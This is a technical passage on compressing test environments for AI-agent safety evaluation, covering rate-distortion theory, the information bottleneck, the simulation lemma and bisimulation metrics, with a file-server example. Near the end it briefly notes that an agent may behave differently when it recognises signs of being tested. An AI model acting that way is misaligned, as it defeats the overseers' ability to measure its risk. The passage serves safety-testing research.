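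The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gives the same answer for the server. With λ = 4.25 bits per error, which corresponds to the row with 5% traffic errors, it starts with the backup missing in 50% of test episodes. That share falls to 5.9% after one round, 0.9% after two and 0.2% after three, and continues towards zero. The traffic flag stays at even odds throughout.

The 0.919-bit code is very accurate by its own distortion measure, with two wrong flags per hundred episodes. Yet every file in the resulting test environment has a backup. An agent that deletes a file in every episode would do harm in 1% of deployment episodes and in none of the tests. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the test from deployment is infinite.

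### How the distortion measure decides what survives

The code omits the backup flag because doing so adds only 0.01 errors per episode. Storing the flag perfectly would take only 0.081 bits, less than a tenth of what the code uses for traffic, but the first 0.081 bits about traffic remove about 0.17 errors. The distortion measure does not account for the fact that deletion is harmful only when the backup is missing. A tester who gave more weight to errors in the backup flag would get a different code for the same server.

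For independent, normally distributed quantities and squared error, Cover and Thomas show that each additional bit about a quantity can divide its error by four. Quantities whose variance is below a common error level get no bits, so a simulator built this way would hold them at their average value. Because variance depends on the units, a tester who measures a gripper's position in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, which can be enough to make the simulator preserve the position precisely instead of discarding it.

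Cover and Thomas also give an example where squared error is too strict. If a recording of speech starts a moment late, the squared error is large, but a listener hears nearly the same thing. Comparing screenshots pixel by pixel would cause a similar problem when a page has scrolled slightly.

Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, include the harm from each confusion in the distortion measure. For an animal, mistaking a tiger for a bush is worse than mistaking a bush for a tiger, and confusing a tiger with a lion may not matter. An efficient animal can use one internal state for both cats but needs a separate one for bushes. Similarly, a test environment can use one setting for two server faults that call for the same response, even if they look nothing alike in the code.

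They also asked how the number of bits grows as the environment gets more complicated. They drew the costs of confusion at random and made all N states equally likely. If the tolerated distortion is above the smallest cost of any confusion, the required bits level off as N grows, because each state acquires more harmless substitutes. With exponentially distributed costs and a tolerance of 1% of the average cost of guessing, 6.6 bits are always enough. If the tolerance D is below the smallest cost, d_min, the requirement keeps growing:

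R(D) ≥ (1 − D/d_min) · log₂ N.

At half the smallest cost, for example, each doubling of the number of states adds at least half a bit to this bound. The result is encouraging for testers of complicated environments, since an office with ten thousand kinds of document may need no more bits than one with a hundred. But it depends on new states having harmless substitutes. Random costs guarantee that, whereas a real environment may add hazards that resemble nothing else in it.

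### Limits of the theory

R(D) constrains only the average distortion. Cover and Thomas note that a tester might prefer to limit the largest error in a sequence, and that the theory does not apply directly to that case.

The standard theory also assumes that episodes are independent and that the distortion assigned to an error does not depend on what came before. The second assumption rarely holds within an episode. If a simulated folder shows a file that the agent saw disappear a moment earlier, the contradiction may be worse than either error alone. *Subjective Distortion* (Abin, Gohari and Eckford, 2026) studies distortion measures that depend on the previous output as well as the current one. An exact formula for the rate exists, but it involves infinitely long sequences and is generally intractable, so the paper derives upper and lower bounds. The bounds are equal when the dependence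 on the previous output disappears.

Short blocks need more bits than R(D). Suppose a tester stores 1 bit for every two episodes of server traffic. Keeping the first episode's traffic level and guessing the second gives the wrong level in a quarter of episodes, and Krishnamachari shows that no code for two episodes does better. With long blocks, 0.189 bits per episode would achieve the same accuracy instead of 0.5. For blocks of moderate length, Krishnamachari gives the approximation

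rate ≈ R(D) + c · √(V/n), with V = p(1 − p) · [log₂((1 − p)/p)]²,

where c depends on how often the tester will let a block exceed the distortion limit. For the traffic flag V is zero. For the backup flag it is 0.44, a heavy penalty for a flag that needs so few bits. If a tester codes 1,000 episodes at a time, wants at most 0.5% of the backup flags wrong, and accepts failure in 5% of blocks, the rate rises from 0.035 to about 0.07 bits. A block of 1,000 episodes contains ten missing backups on average but can easily contain fifteen, and the code has to allow for that.

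The penalty can also be negligible. A tester who records only the traffic flag and always provides a backup uses 1 bit per episode and makes 0.01 errors. The theoretical minimum for that accuracy is 0.990 bits.

The theory takes the probabilities of the source as given, but a tester has to estimate them. In logs of 200 episodes, there is a 13% chance that no episode has a missing backup. The tester would then assign the flag an entropy of zero, and the code would omit it at any budget. The probabilities also depend on the agent's behaviour. If a new agent switched backups off, so that they were missing in 20% of its episodes, the optimal code would start to record the flag at a budget of 0.278 bits instead of 0.919.

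Keeping fewer bits does not necessarily save computing time. As Marzen and DeDeo explain, 2 to the power I(X; Z) is a lower limit on the effective number of states that any mechanism must store, and it places no limit on the work needed to produce them. The random code in Cover and Thomas's proof would need a list of 2⁹¹⁹ reconstructions to handle 1,000 episodes at 0.919 bits each, far too many for any computer to search. In an ordinary simulator, the backup flag takes one bit of memory however rarely it changes, and deleting it would not make the program faster. A simulation of water flowing from a fixed starting point may run for hours even though its outcome has zero entropy.

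## Keeping only predictive information: the information bottleneck

A tester could repair the two-flag code by giving a wrong backup flag more weight than a wrong traffic flag, but would have to choose the weight. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, saw this as the main weakness of rate-distortion theory, because an arbitrary distortion measure amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. In their example, a transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the recording and keeps all the words, but is useless for identifying the speaker. They proposed naming a second variable, such as the words or the speaker, and keeping the information that helps predict it.

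### A distortion measure that comes from the data

Let X be what the tester compresses, T the compressed description, and Y the relevance variable, the quantity about which T must stay informative. T depends on X alone. The information bottleneck chooses the probabilities p(t | x) that minimise

I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y).

The multiplier β is the number of bits worth storing to gain one bit about Y. At β = 0, the best T has a single value. As β grows, T becomes more detailed.

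T can never carry more information about Y than X does. The shortfall is

I(X; Y) − I(T; Y) = average of D(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t)).

Since I(X; Y) is fixed, minimising the first expression is the same as minimising I(X; T) plus β times this average divergence. This sum is the Lagrangian of rate-distortion theory, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distortion measure. The more replacing x by t changes the prediction of Y, the greater the distortion. The tester has to choose Y instead of a distortion measure.

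The algorithm resembles Blahut-Arimoto with an extra step, because the predictions p(y | t) depend on the code and change along with it:

1. Set p(t | x) proportional to p(t) · 2^(−β·D), where D is the divergence between the predictions from x and from t.
2. Recompute how often each t occurs.
3. Recompute p(y | t) as the average prediction of the states that t represents, and repeat.

Because of the extra step, this procedure may stop at a local minimum, whereas Blahut-Arimoto finds the global one. Users therefore typically run the procedure from many starting points.

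According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the use of mutual information here was at first based on intuition and was later connected to a standard coding problem. In that problem, someone sees t, predicts Y, and is scored by logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ p(y | t) for the value y that occurs. The average divergence is the extra loss from seeing T instead of X.

### The file server with harm as the relevance variable

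In the file-server example, let Y record whether deleting a file would do harm, which is the case exactly when the backup is missing. Then I(X; Y) = H(0.01) = 0.081 bits. The backup flag carries all of this information and the traffic flag carries none, so a code that stores only the backup flag needs 0.081 bits and loses no information about Y. The 0.919-bit code that was optimal under Hamming distortion keeps no information about Y.

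The two methods also fill in missing details differently. Under Hamming distortion, a tester who stores nothing about the backup always provides one. In the bottleneck, an empty T still gives the prediction p(y), a 1% chance of harm, and a simulator could draw harm at random with that probability. The overall rate of harm would be right for an agent that deletes files whether or not there is a backup, but wrong for an agent that checks for one first, since that agent does no harm in deployment but would seem to do harm in 1% of test deletions. Storing the 0.081 bits avoids this error by linking harm to whether a backup exists, which the agent can check.

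Storing only part of the flag gains little. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that when X completely determines Y, as the backup flag does here, each bit stored yields at most one bit about Y, until T contains everything relevant and further bits yield nothing. For any β below 1 the best T is empty, and for any β above 1 it contains the whole flag. Intermediate codes exist but are trivial, such as one that records half of the missing backups, chosen at random, using 0.035 bits. Much the same holds when X almost determines Y, so a tester who varies β to find a range of useful simplifications may find only the empty T and the whole flag.

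### Compressing the past to predict the future

To simplify a whole environment, a tester can let X be the past and Y the future. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connected the newly introduced bottleneck to computational mechanics. *Structure or Noise?* (Still and Crutchfield, 2007) later used the bottleneck to approximate causal states, which are classes of histories that give the same prediction of the future. The distortion is the divergence between the future predicted from the full history and the future predicted from T. The values of T are lossy causal states, which group histories whose predicted futures are similar but not identical.

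The information bottleneck avoids the problem with pairwise tolerances, which do not produce clear groups, by comparing each history with the average prediction of a group rather than with every other history in it. A history that lies between two groups can belong to each with some probability.

As β grows, the penalty for grouping histories with different predictions increases. In the limit, each history is assigned with certainty to the group that best predicts its future, and two histories share a group only if their futures have identical probabilities. Still and Crutchfield proved that this limit recovers the exact causal states, which are the states of the epsilon-transducer for a process without actions.

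They traced the whole curve for a simple random source of 0s and 1s that has infinitely many causal states. They started with a small β, where all histories share one state, and the states split as they raised β by 10% at a time. The exact model for five-step histories and two-step futures had six states.

| States kept | Bits about the past | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
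| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

They judged three states a good compromise, because going down to two saves 0.62 bits but more than quadruples the loss.

### Starting from causal states instead of raw histories

The windows of five and two steps were short because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) puts the practical limit at a table with about 100,000 rows and columns, which covers 16 steps of a process with two outcomes. For an interface with two actions and two outcomes, a table of that size would cover only eight steps.

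Short windows can give badly wrong answers even for simple processes. In the Even Process, 1s always come in runs of even length between 0s. An observer needs to know only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, but a window of only 1s does not reveal this. The past carries 0.918 bits about the future, and capturing 90% of that takes about eight steps of history and eight of future. An earlier calculation with three steps of history and two of future captured 27%.

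Marzen and Crutchfield solve this by first finding the exact causal states and then compressing those. They also group futures that imply the same probabilities for the past into reverse-time causal states. They proved that compressing the past to predict the future is equivalent to compressing the causal states to predict the reverse-time ones. The Even Process has two causal states and two reverse-time ones, so a table with four entries replaces an endless table of pasts and futures.

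The corrected curve also has a different shape. It is a straight line, because each causal state of the Even Process determines the reverse-time state, just as the backup flag determines the harm. Curves calculated from short windows had several bends, which seemed to mark natural levels of simplification. A tester who relied on those curves would have looked for intermediate models that do not exist.

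In another example, a chaotic process with four causal states, the states most useful for predicting the whole future are not always those that best predict the next step. If a simulator is tuned only to predict the next observation, the distinctions it keeps could therefore be the wrong ones for a long test.

The method still requires a lot of computation. Inferring the exact model from samples is very likely NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time, and the final compression is NP-hard too. Marzen and Crutchfield ran their algorithm from 500 random starting points for each β, which was feasible only because their models were small. A tester who already has a detailed simulator can at least skip the inference from samples.

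### Futures that depend on actions

Rosas and colleagues cite Marzen and Crutchfield's work as one way to go beyond perfect reconstruction. But both predictive methods treat processes that run by themselves, whereas a test environment responds to an agent. The natural extension is to compare predictions for the same future actions, using the distortion

D(p(future outcomes | history, future actions) ‖ p(future outcomes | t, future actions)),

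averaged over action sequences. The tester then has to decide how much weight each action sequence gets. If every sequence gets some weight, the limit of large β is the epsilon-transducer.

Ignoring actions when compressing states can merge states that need different actions. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked which compressed states still allow an agent to learn the best policy. They built a world in which two states lead to the same two places, but the action that leads to each place is swapped. In data from an agent that acts at random, both states have the same future, so a description chosen to predict the next state without the action may merge them. An agent using this description earned 0.5, while the best policy earns 1.0. A description that predicts the future from the state and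 action together was enough to learn the best policy for any reward.

They also examined descriptions that predict which action caused a change. These can discard everything outside the agent's control, even when the reward depends on it. Requiring the description to predict the immediate reward as well does not solve the problem. For example, such a description could lose a backup flag that the agent cannot change.

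### An expert's actions as the relevance variable

Predicting every outcome may preserve far more information than a task needs. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) instead chose Y to be the action of an expert demonstrator, in work that began as a 2019 paper with Dilip Arumugam and others. The method groups states in which the expert acts similarly and weights each state by how often the expert visits it. The aim is to find the smallest set of groups that would still let an agent perform about as well as the expert.

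Abel tested the method on an 11-by-11 grid of cells divided into four rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The expert took the best route but acted at random 5% of the time. With all cells in one group, the resulting policy's expected reward was about 0.45 below the expert's. Two groups were enough to come close to the expert. At β = 1 the algorithm found four groups, which roughly matched the directions in which the expert moves, and larger values of β added groups without improving the policy.

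Abel also claimed that if the average divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the imitator's is at most k nats, the expected loss of value is at most √(2k) times the largest possible value. This is false in general because small deviations accumulate, which the proof does not account for. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step until it presses an off switch, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. An expert who never presses the switch earns 100 points. An imitator that presses it with a probability of 10% at each step earns about 8. The divergence is 0.105, so the loss should be at most 46 points, but it is 92.

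For safety testing there is a further difficulty, which the file server makes plain. Suppose that outcomes eventually reveal both flags, through slow responses and failed attempts to restore files. Suppose also that the expert runs maintenance jobs only when traffic is quiet and never deletes anything. Keeping all the relevant information then requires the following:

| Relevance variable Y | Bits about traffic | Bits about the backup |
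|---|---|---|
| All future outcomes | 1 | 0.081 |
| The expert's actions | 1 | 0 |
| Harm from a deletion | 0 | 0.081 |

The expert's actions do not depend on the backup because the expert is careful enough not to need it. A test environment built around this expert would therefore omit the detail that makes a careless agent dangerous. Expert actions are a good basis for testing whether an agent can do a job, but a poor one for testing what it might do wrong.

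### Harms that nobody named

Of the choices of Y in the table, a harm event allows the smallest code but is also the narrowest. If an agent can also crash the server by starting a large job while traffic is busy, a code built to predict only deletions will have discarded the flag needed to predict the crash. The tester can add crashes to Y, but only after thinking of them. Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, point out that Y can be any coarse summary of the future, so a tester could list many harms or use broad categories such as "a user loses data". Each addition brings the code closer to the one that predicts all future outcomes. Even a code for all outcomes misses harms that never show up in the agent's outcomes, such as the loss of a stranger's files.

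The method also assumes that the joint probabilities of X and Y are known, as Tishby and colleagues stated explicitly. Rakelly and colleagues assumed data from a policy that reaches every state. Logs from a cautious agent meet neither condition. If the agent never deleted a file, its logs contain no harm from deletion, so the estimated I(X; Y) is zero and the best code is empty at every β. To learn what would happen if a deletion occurred, the tester may need to force some deletions in an isolated copy.

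Abel's method has a similar problem when the new agent, rather than the expert, determines which states occur, because the weights then change with the agent's behaviour. A modified algorithm converged in the four-room grid, but Abel left open whether it always converges.

### Rare events and average loss

Naming a harm as something to predict doesn't guarantee that the code will keep information about it, because the bottleneck minimises an average loss. If the code stores nothing about the backup, a harmful deletion has a predicted probability of 1%, so the logarithmic loss when one occurs is 6.6 bits. Harmful deletions occur in only one episode out of a hundred, so they add just 0.066 bits to the average.

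This matters when Y includes common outcomes as well as rare ones. Let Y consist of the server's response time, which traffic determines, and harm from a deletion. Suppose users still need only half of the deleted files, so a missing backup leads to harm half the time. The backup flag still takes 0.081 bits to store but now carries only 0.035 bits about harm, while each bit about traffic yields a full bit about response time. For any β between 1 and 2, the best code stores traffic perfectly and nothing about the backup, and it retains 97% of the relevant information. Raising β above 2 restores information about the backup, but a tester who looked only at the 97% would see no reason to raise it. The code would score very differently on measures that give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

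### Estimating the information from data

The server's probabilities are known exactly, but those of a real environment have to be estimated from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information that holds with 99% confidence for any distribution. From N samples, such a method will almost never give a bound above 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million episodes that is about 47 bits, however much information the past carries about the future.

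A yes-or-no harm variable contains at most 1 bit, so this ceiling doesn't affect it, but information about it is hard to estimate when the harm is rare. McAllester and Stratos show that an event with probability 1/N or less has at least a 25% chance of being absent from all N samples. If the harm is absent from the samples, the estimated information about it is zero.

Complex observations make estimation harder still. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain that traditional methods need exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows, and often fail beyond about ten dimensions. For example, if each of ten dimensions has ten distinguishable levels, the tester needs far more than ten billion samples. In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, Leighton and colleagues (2026) describe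 the same exponential growth for recordings of neurons, and make progress by assuming that the responses are conditionally independent.

Neural networks can do better if a few hidden variables account for the dependence between X and Y. In such cases, Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained reliable estimates for 500-dimensional data from as few as 256 samples. Their procedure repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data to detect bias, reports confidence intervals, and flags unreliable results. Many simulators probably meet the condition, since a few variables may determine thousands of pixels. But an accurate estimate of the total can still hide the loss of information about a rare hazard. If the total is 10 bits, a 1% error is 0.1 bits, which is more than the backup flag's entire 0.081 bits.

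## Measuring loss by value and behaviour

A code can keep 97% of the relevant information and still leave out the detail that decides whether an agent does harm. A tester may therefore prefer to compare what the agent achieves or does in each environment. Reinforcement learning measures achievement by value, the expected total reward from a given state, with each step usually counting slightly less than the one before:

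V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ is below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The maximum is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

### Small errors at every step

The simulation lemma, which dates from 2002, limits how much the value of one policy can differ between two environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the usual proof. Suppose the two environments give the same rewards, and that for every state and action the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is at most ε. Let Δ be the largest difference in value from any state. After one step, at most ε of the probability has gone to the wrong place, which can cost at most the full range of values, 1/(1 − γ). The rest of the difference comes from errors in the values of the next states, which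 are at most Δ. Both parts arise one step later, so γ multiplies them:

Δ ≤ γ · ε/(1 − γ) + γ · Δ, and therefore Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the value error is at most 9.9 out of 100. For the same ε and γ = 0.999, it is at most 999 out of 1,000, so the bound excludes almost none of the possible errors.

The proof is wasteful because it adds a new error of ε at every step, even after the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the probability that the two distributions share. It starts at 1 and keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of itself at each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. The resulting limit is

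Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which gives 9.0 out of 100 for γ = 0.99 and about 500 out of 1,000 for γ = 0.999. No general bound can be tighter. If an agent earns 1 point per step forever in deployment, but in the test environment has a probability ε at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing, the two values differ by exactly this amount.

In both versions, ε is the error in the worst state. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) proves a version that averages the error over states, weighted by how often one policy visits them. Suppose a test environment is exact except in one state, where it is completely wrong, and the agent spends one step in 10,000 there. The worst-case ε is 1, so the original lemma gives no useful limit on the value error. The weighted ε is 0.0001, which limits the value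 error to about 1 point out of 100. But this limit does not apply to another agent that seeks out the faulty state.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends per-step tolerances to partially observed environments. An ε-homomorphism maps the states, actions and outcomes of one transducer to those of another. For every state and action, the joint distribution of the next state and the outcome must be within total variation distance ε of the other transducer's. The starting distributions must also match to within ε. The map is an approximate reduction if it leaves actions and outcomes unchanged and uses every state of the second transducer.

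When a tester simplifies an environment in stages, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each stage. For example, two successive simplifications with errors of 0.01 each have a combined error of at most 0.02. The tester can therefore keep a running total of the error, which was not possible with pairwise tolerances between states.

Cifuentes also bounds the effect on the interface. The bound applies to the sum over n of γⁿ times the largest total variation distance for any sequence of n actions. After an ε-reduction, this sum is at most ε/(1 − γ)², which is 10 on a scale of about 100 when ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. Without discounting, there is no useful bound. For example, a server that crashes permanently with a probability of 0.1% per step is very close at each step to one that never crashes, but the probability that it has crashed after 5,000 steps is 99.3%.

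Two interfaces can also be close when their epsilon-transducers are not. If two environments behave very differently after one history, their predictive states must differ there, however improbable that history is. Cifuentes constructs interfaces whose distance shrinks towards zero while the error of any approximate reduction between their epsilon-transducers stays at 0.5 or more. A stricter distance avoids this by comparing the futures after every possible history, regardless of its probability. It equals 1 if a history is possible in one environment but not in the other. If a file server's backup is missing in 1% of episodes, and a failed attempt to restore a file is the only sign, a test environment that always provides a backup is at an ordinary distance of 0.01 from the server and a stricter distance of 1.

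Tolerating errors does not guarantee a unique smallest ordinary transducer. Cifuentes proved that, for one simple interface, no single implementation approximates all the others with an error below 1. But if transducers can have negative weights and an interface needs only finitely many dimensions, the smallest models of nearby interfaces are approximately reducible to that interface's own smallest model.

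### Weighing errors by their consequences

Total variation counts every misplaced unit of probability equally, whether it leads to a slightly slower server or a destroyed one. Bisimulation metrics, which Ferns and colleagues introduced in 2004, weight it by what happens next. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between two states as

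d(s, s′) = max over actions a of { |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W(s, s′, a) }.

Here R is the reward and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Although d is defined in terms of itself, a program can compute it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they settle. States at distance zero behave identically as far as rewards are concerned.

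Suppose a server update fails with a probability of 10% from state s and 11% from state s′. A working server then earns 1 point per step forever, and a failed one earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the working and failed states are 100 points apart. One percent of the probability has to move between them, so d(s, s′) = 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99. If a failed server still earned 0.9 points per step, the distance would be 0.099, although the total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases. In the first case, a third state with a 12% failure rate would be 1.98 from s, twice as far as s′ is.

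Tao and colleagues extended the metric to compare states from two different environments, which may offer different actions. The distance between a state in the test environment and one in deployment is at least the difference between their optimal values. If the two environments share their states, actions and rewards, the distance is at most γε/(1 − γ)², the same bound as in the simulation lemma.

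They also considered an agent that learns the best policy in the test environment and then follows it in deployment. This agent loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between matching states, compared with the best deployment policy. This limit is often too loose to use. For example, with a distance of 0.99 and γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of 198 points out of a possible 100. In experiments on random environments with 20 states and five actions, the actual loss never exceeded twice the largest distance, without the factor 1/(1 − γ). They have no proof that this always holds.

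Estimating the metric takes a lot of data. For an environment with 20 states, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the sample-size formula requires about six million samples of each action in each state to get distances right to within 1 point out of 10 with 95% confidence. The practical algorithm assumes that the simulator is fully known and the real system is known only through logs. It keeps only states with enough samples in the logs, which makes the calculation feasible but drops rarely visited states that may contain hazards.

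Approximate information states apply a similar idea to histories. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider an agent that keeps a running summary z of its history. The summary is an information state if z and the next action are enough to predict the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. It need not predict any other outcome, so it can be smaller than the epsilon-transducer's state. In an approximate information state, the reward prediction may be wrong by ε and the summary prediction by δ. An agent that plans as if the summary were exact then loses at most

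2/(1 − γ) · (ε + γδρ),

where ρ measures how much values vary in the simplified model. If δ comes from total variation, δρ is the total variation distance multiplied by the gap between the model's highest and lowest values. Suppose the rewards are exact, the total variation distance is 0.001 and γ = 0.99. If values range over the full 100 points, the possible loss is 19.8 points, but if they range over only 5 points it is 0.99. A tester can compute the range from the simplified model alone.

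The errors ε and δ are discounted averages over time, so a mistake at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the first step. This weighting suits a discounted reward but would be a poor way to count lost files.

### Environments that give the same values

Grimm and colleagues proposed value equivalence, which compares single steps of planning and doesn't require states or probabilities to match. The comparison uses a policy π and a function V that gives every state a score. In each environment, it adds the expected reward from following π for one step to the expected score of the next state. The environments are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of score functions if the results agree from every state for every pairing of a policy and a score function. If the sets include every possible policy and score function, only the true environment qualifies. With smaller sets,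 simpler environments can also qualify.

In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) turned this into a distortion measure, defined as the largest squared disagreement over all the chosen policies, score functions and states. The source being compressed is the agent's belief about the true environment, as in their other paper on compressing environments. They proved that considering fewer policies or score functions never increases the number of bits needed.

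One example is an environment made up of many independent worlds, where each action applies to all of them at once. Rewards in the nth world are at most 1/n. As the permitted distortion D grows, the agent can ignore more of the high-numbered worlds, because they contribute little to the total reward. Over an episode of H steps, the simplification reduces the agent's score by at most 2H√D points, in addition to what it loses while learning. To limit this reduction to at most 1 point over 100 steps, D must be at most 0.000025.

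The measure takes the worst case over policies and states but averages over possible environments. If a tester believes there is a 1% chance that deployment has no backups, an error of 1 in that case adds only 0.01 to the average distortion. Arumugam and Van Roy also give a version that compares only the values of actions under the best policy, which makes learning more efficient according to their bounds.

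### Which policies each measure covers

Guarantees about the best policy have limited use in testing, because the agent under test is rarely the best possible. Suppose an agent on the file server can check for a backup without losing any reward. The best agent always checks and never does harm, so it gets the same reward whether backups are sometimes missing or always present. The two environments therefore have the same optimal value, but an agent that doesn't check does harm only in the one where backups are sometimes missing.

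| Measure | Policies covered |
|---|---|
| Largest per-step error (simulation lemma, ε-reduction) | Every policy |
| Per-step error weighted by visits | The policy that supplied the visits |
| Distance between interfaces | Every fixed sequence of actions |
| Bisimulation metric | The best policy in each environment |
| Bisimulation metric for one policy | That policy |
| Value equivalence | Every policy in the chosen set |
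| Approximate information state | The policy planned with the summary, or a given policy that uses only the summary |
| Distance between joint processes | The tested agent |

A measure that covers every fixed sequence of actions can miss what an agent does by reacting to what it observes. Suppose a lock displays a random two-digit code and opens if a robot enters it, but the lock in the test environment is jammed. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance has a 1% chance of matching the code, so the distance between the interfaces is 0.01. But a robot that reads the code and enters it will always open the lock in deployment and never in the test. The largest per-step error reveals this problem: it is 1, because it includes the case where the robot enters the displayed code.

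The bisimulation metric for one policy, also from Tao and colleagues, averages rewards and transitions over the policy's own choices instead of taking the worst action. It limits the difference in that policy's value, whether the policy is good or bad. For approximate information states, Sinha and Mahajan give a limit half as large as the earlier one when the policy is fixed in advance, provided that it chooses actions using only the summary. A language model that can reread its whole transcript doesn't meet this condition. The simulation lemma, with histories as the states, covers such agents too if the summary also predicts the next observation to within ε after every history.

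A tester who cares about only one agent can also leave out actions that agent never takes. Baltieri and colleagues distinguish models of the environment, which predict outcomes for any actions, from models of the agent, which predict actions for any outcomes. A joint model predicts the actions and outcomes that the two produce together, with no outside input. For a fixed agent, the test environment and deployment each give a single probability distribution over transcripts, so a tester can compare them by the total variation distance between their distributions.

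Baltieri and colleagues proved that the joint model determines the environment model restricted to situations the agent can reach. A joint distance measured for one version of an agent may therefore be wrong after further training or new instructions.

### A side effect that the reward ignores

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for freeing enough disk space. In deployment it can clear a cache or delete a colleague's photographs, and either action frees the same amount of space. The test environment records only how much space is free. The rewards are the same with or without the photographs, so the bisimulation distance between those two states is zero. The optimal values also match, and the environments are value equivalent for all policies that ignore what the files contain. The agent's test score would be the same whether it deleted the photographs in 30% of episodes or in none.

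Exact bisimulation of the interface would have kept the photographs if the agent could later notice that they were gone. Compression guided by reward-based measures can remove even details that the agent sees. Removing them may also change the agent's behaviour, because an agent that would hesitate to delete someone's photographs might readily delete an unlabelled 40-gigabyte block.

The same mathematics works if the tester replaces the task reward with one that measures harm, though the tester still has to think of the harm beforehand. If the reward is 1 when the agent first destroys the photographs and 0 otherwise, with no discounting within a finite episode, the value of a policy is its probability of doing this harm. The states with and without the photographs are then no longer equivalent.

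Subtracting a penalty from the task reward is less reliable, because errors in the two can cancel. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each completed task and loses 1 point for each episode in which it does harm. In deployment it completes every task but does harm in 10% of episodes, so its average score is 0.9. In a test environment it completes 90% of tasks and never does harm, so its average score is also 0.9. Comparing the reward and the penalty separately shows that the test environment understates both task completion and harm.

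### Environments that train agents well

An environment can preserve an agent's eventual performance while barely resembling deployment. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks as environments. Each network took a state and an action and produced the next state and a reward. They trained a new agent entirely inside each network, scored it on ten episodes of the real task, and adjusted the network to raise that score, without rewarding resemblance to the real task.

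One task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Agents trained in the synthetic versions needed an average of 6,818 steps, about 60% fewer than the 16,887 needed by agents trained on the real task. Agents trained in one randomly chosen synthetic version scored an average of 199.3 out of 200 on the real task, although they met states and rewards there that had been rare in training. Unlike the real task, the synthetic version had no limit on the pole's angle, and its rewards varied more. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the distorted states steer agents towards situations that matter for learning.

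The method's success depended on the agents. Networks adjusted using only one set of training parameters worked worst when those parameters changed. Transfer to a closely related learning algorithm succeeded, but transfer to a less similar one was limited. With the computing power used, the method also failed on the HalfCheetah and Humanoid tasks, which involve controlling simulated bodies. Creating a synthetic environment took more interaction with the real environment than training one agent directly, so it reduces the total only if many agents use it.

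Agents trained in these environments perform very well in the real ones, but this is little evidence that the environments are accurate tests. Training only requires that better policies earn more reward than worse ones. If every reward were ten times too large, the best policy would be the same, but every value would be wrong. A synthetic CartPole could likewise teach an agent to balance the pole without giving a usable estimate of how often the pole will fall. To get that estimate, a tester needs an environment in which the agent fails as often as it would in deployment, whether or not that environment is useful for training.

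### The gap in the probability of harm

For a safety test, the most direct measure of loss is the difference between the tested agent's probability of doing harm in deployment and in the test environment:

gap(π) = P(harm | π, deployment) − P(harm | π, test).

A positive gap means that the agent is more dangerous than it appears in the test. The gap depends on both the environment and the agent. In the file server example, the backup is missing in 1% of episodes, and the server is busy in half of all episodes. One test environment keeps the traffic levels accurate but always provides a backup. In another, the backup flag is accurate but the server is never busy.

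| Agent | Harm in deployment | Harm with backup always present | Harm with traffic always quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a file in every episode | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Deletes a file only when the server is busy | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Checks for a backup before deleting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The always-quiet environment keeps all the information about whether a deletion would be harmful, so it scores perfectly under the information bottleneck when harm from a deletion is the relevance variable. But the second agent deletes files in response to traffic, so a test without traffic misses the harm. To estimate how often an agent will do harm, an environment has to preserve both what makes an action harmful and what leads the agent to take it. The latter may include signs that the agent is being tested, if it behaves differently when it recognises them.

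The per-step errors limit the size of the gap. Count harm as a state that the environment never leaves, and include in the state everything the agent can remember. The overlap argument from the simulation lemma then gives

|gap(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

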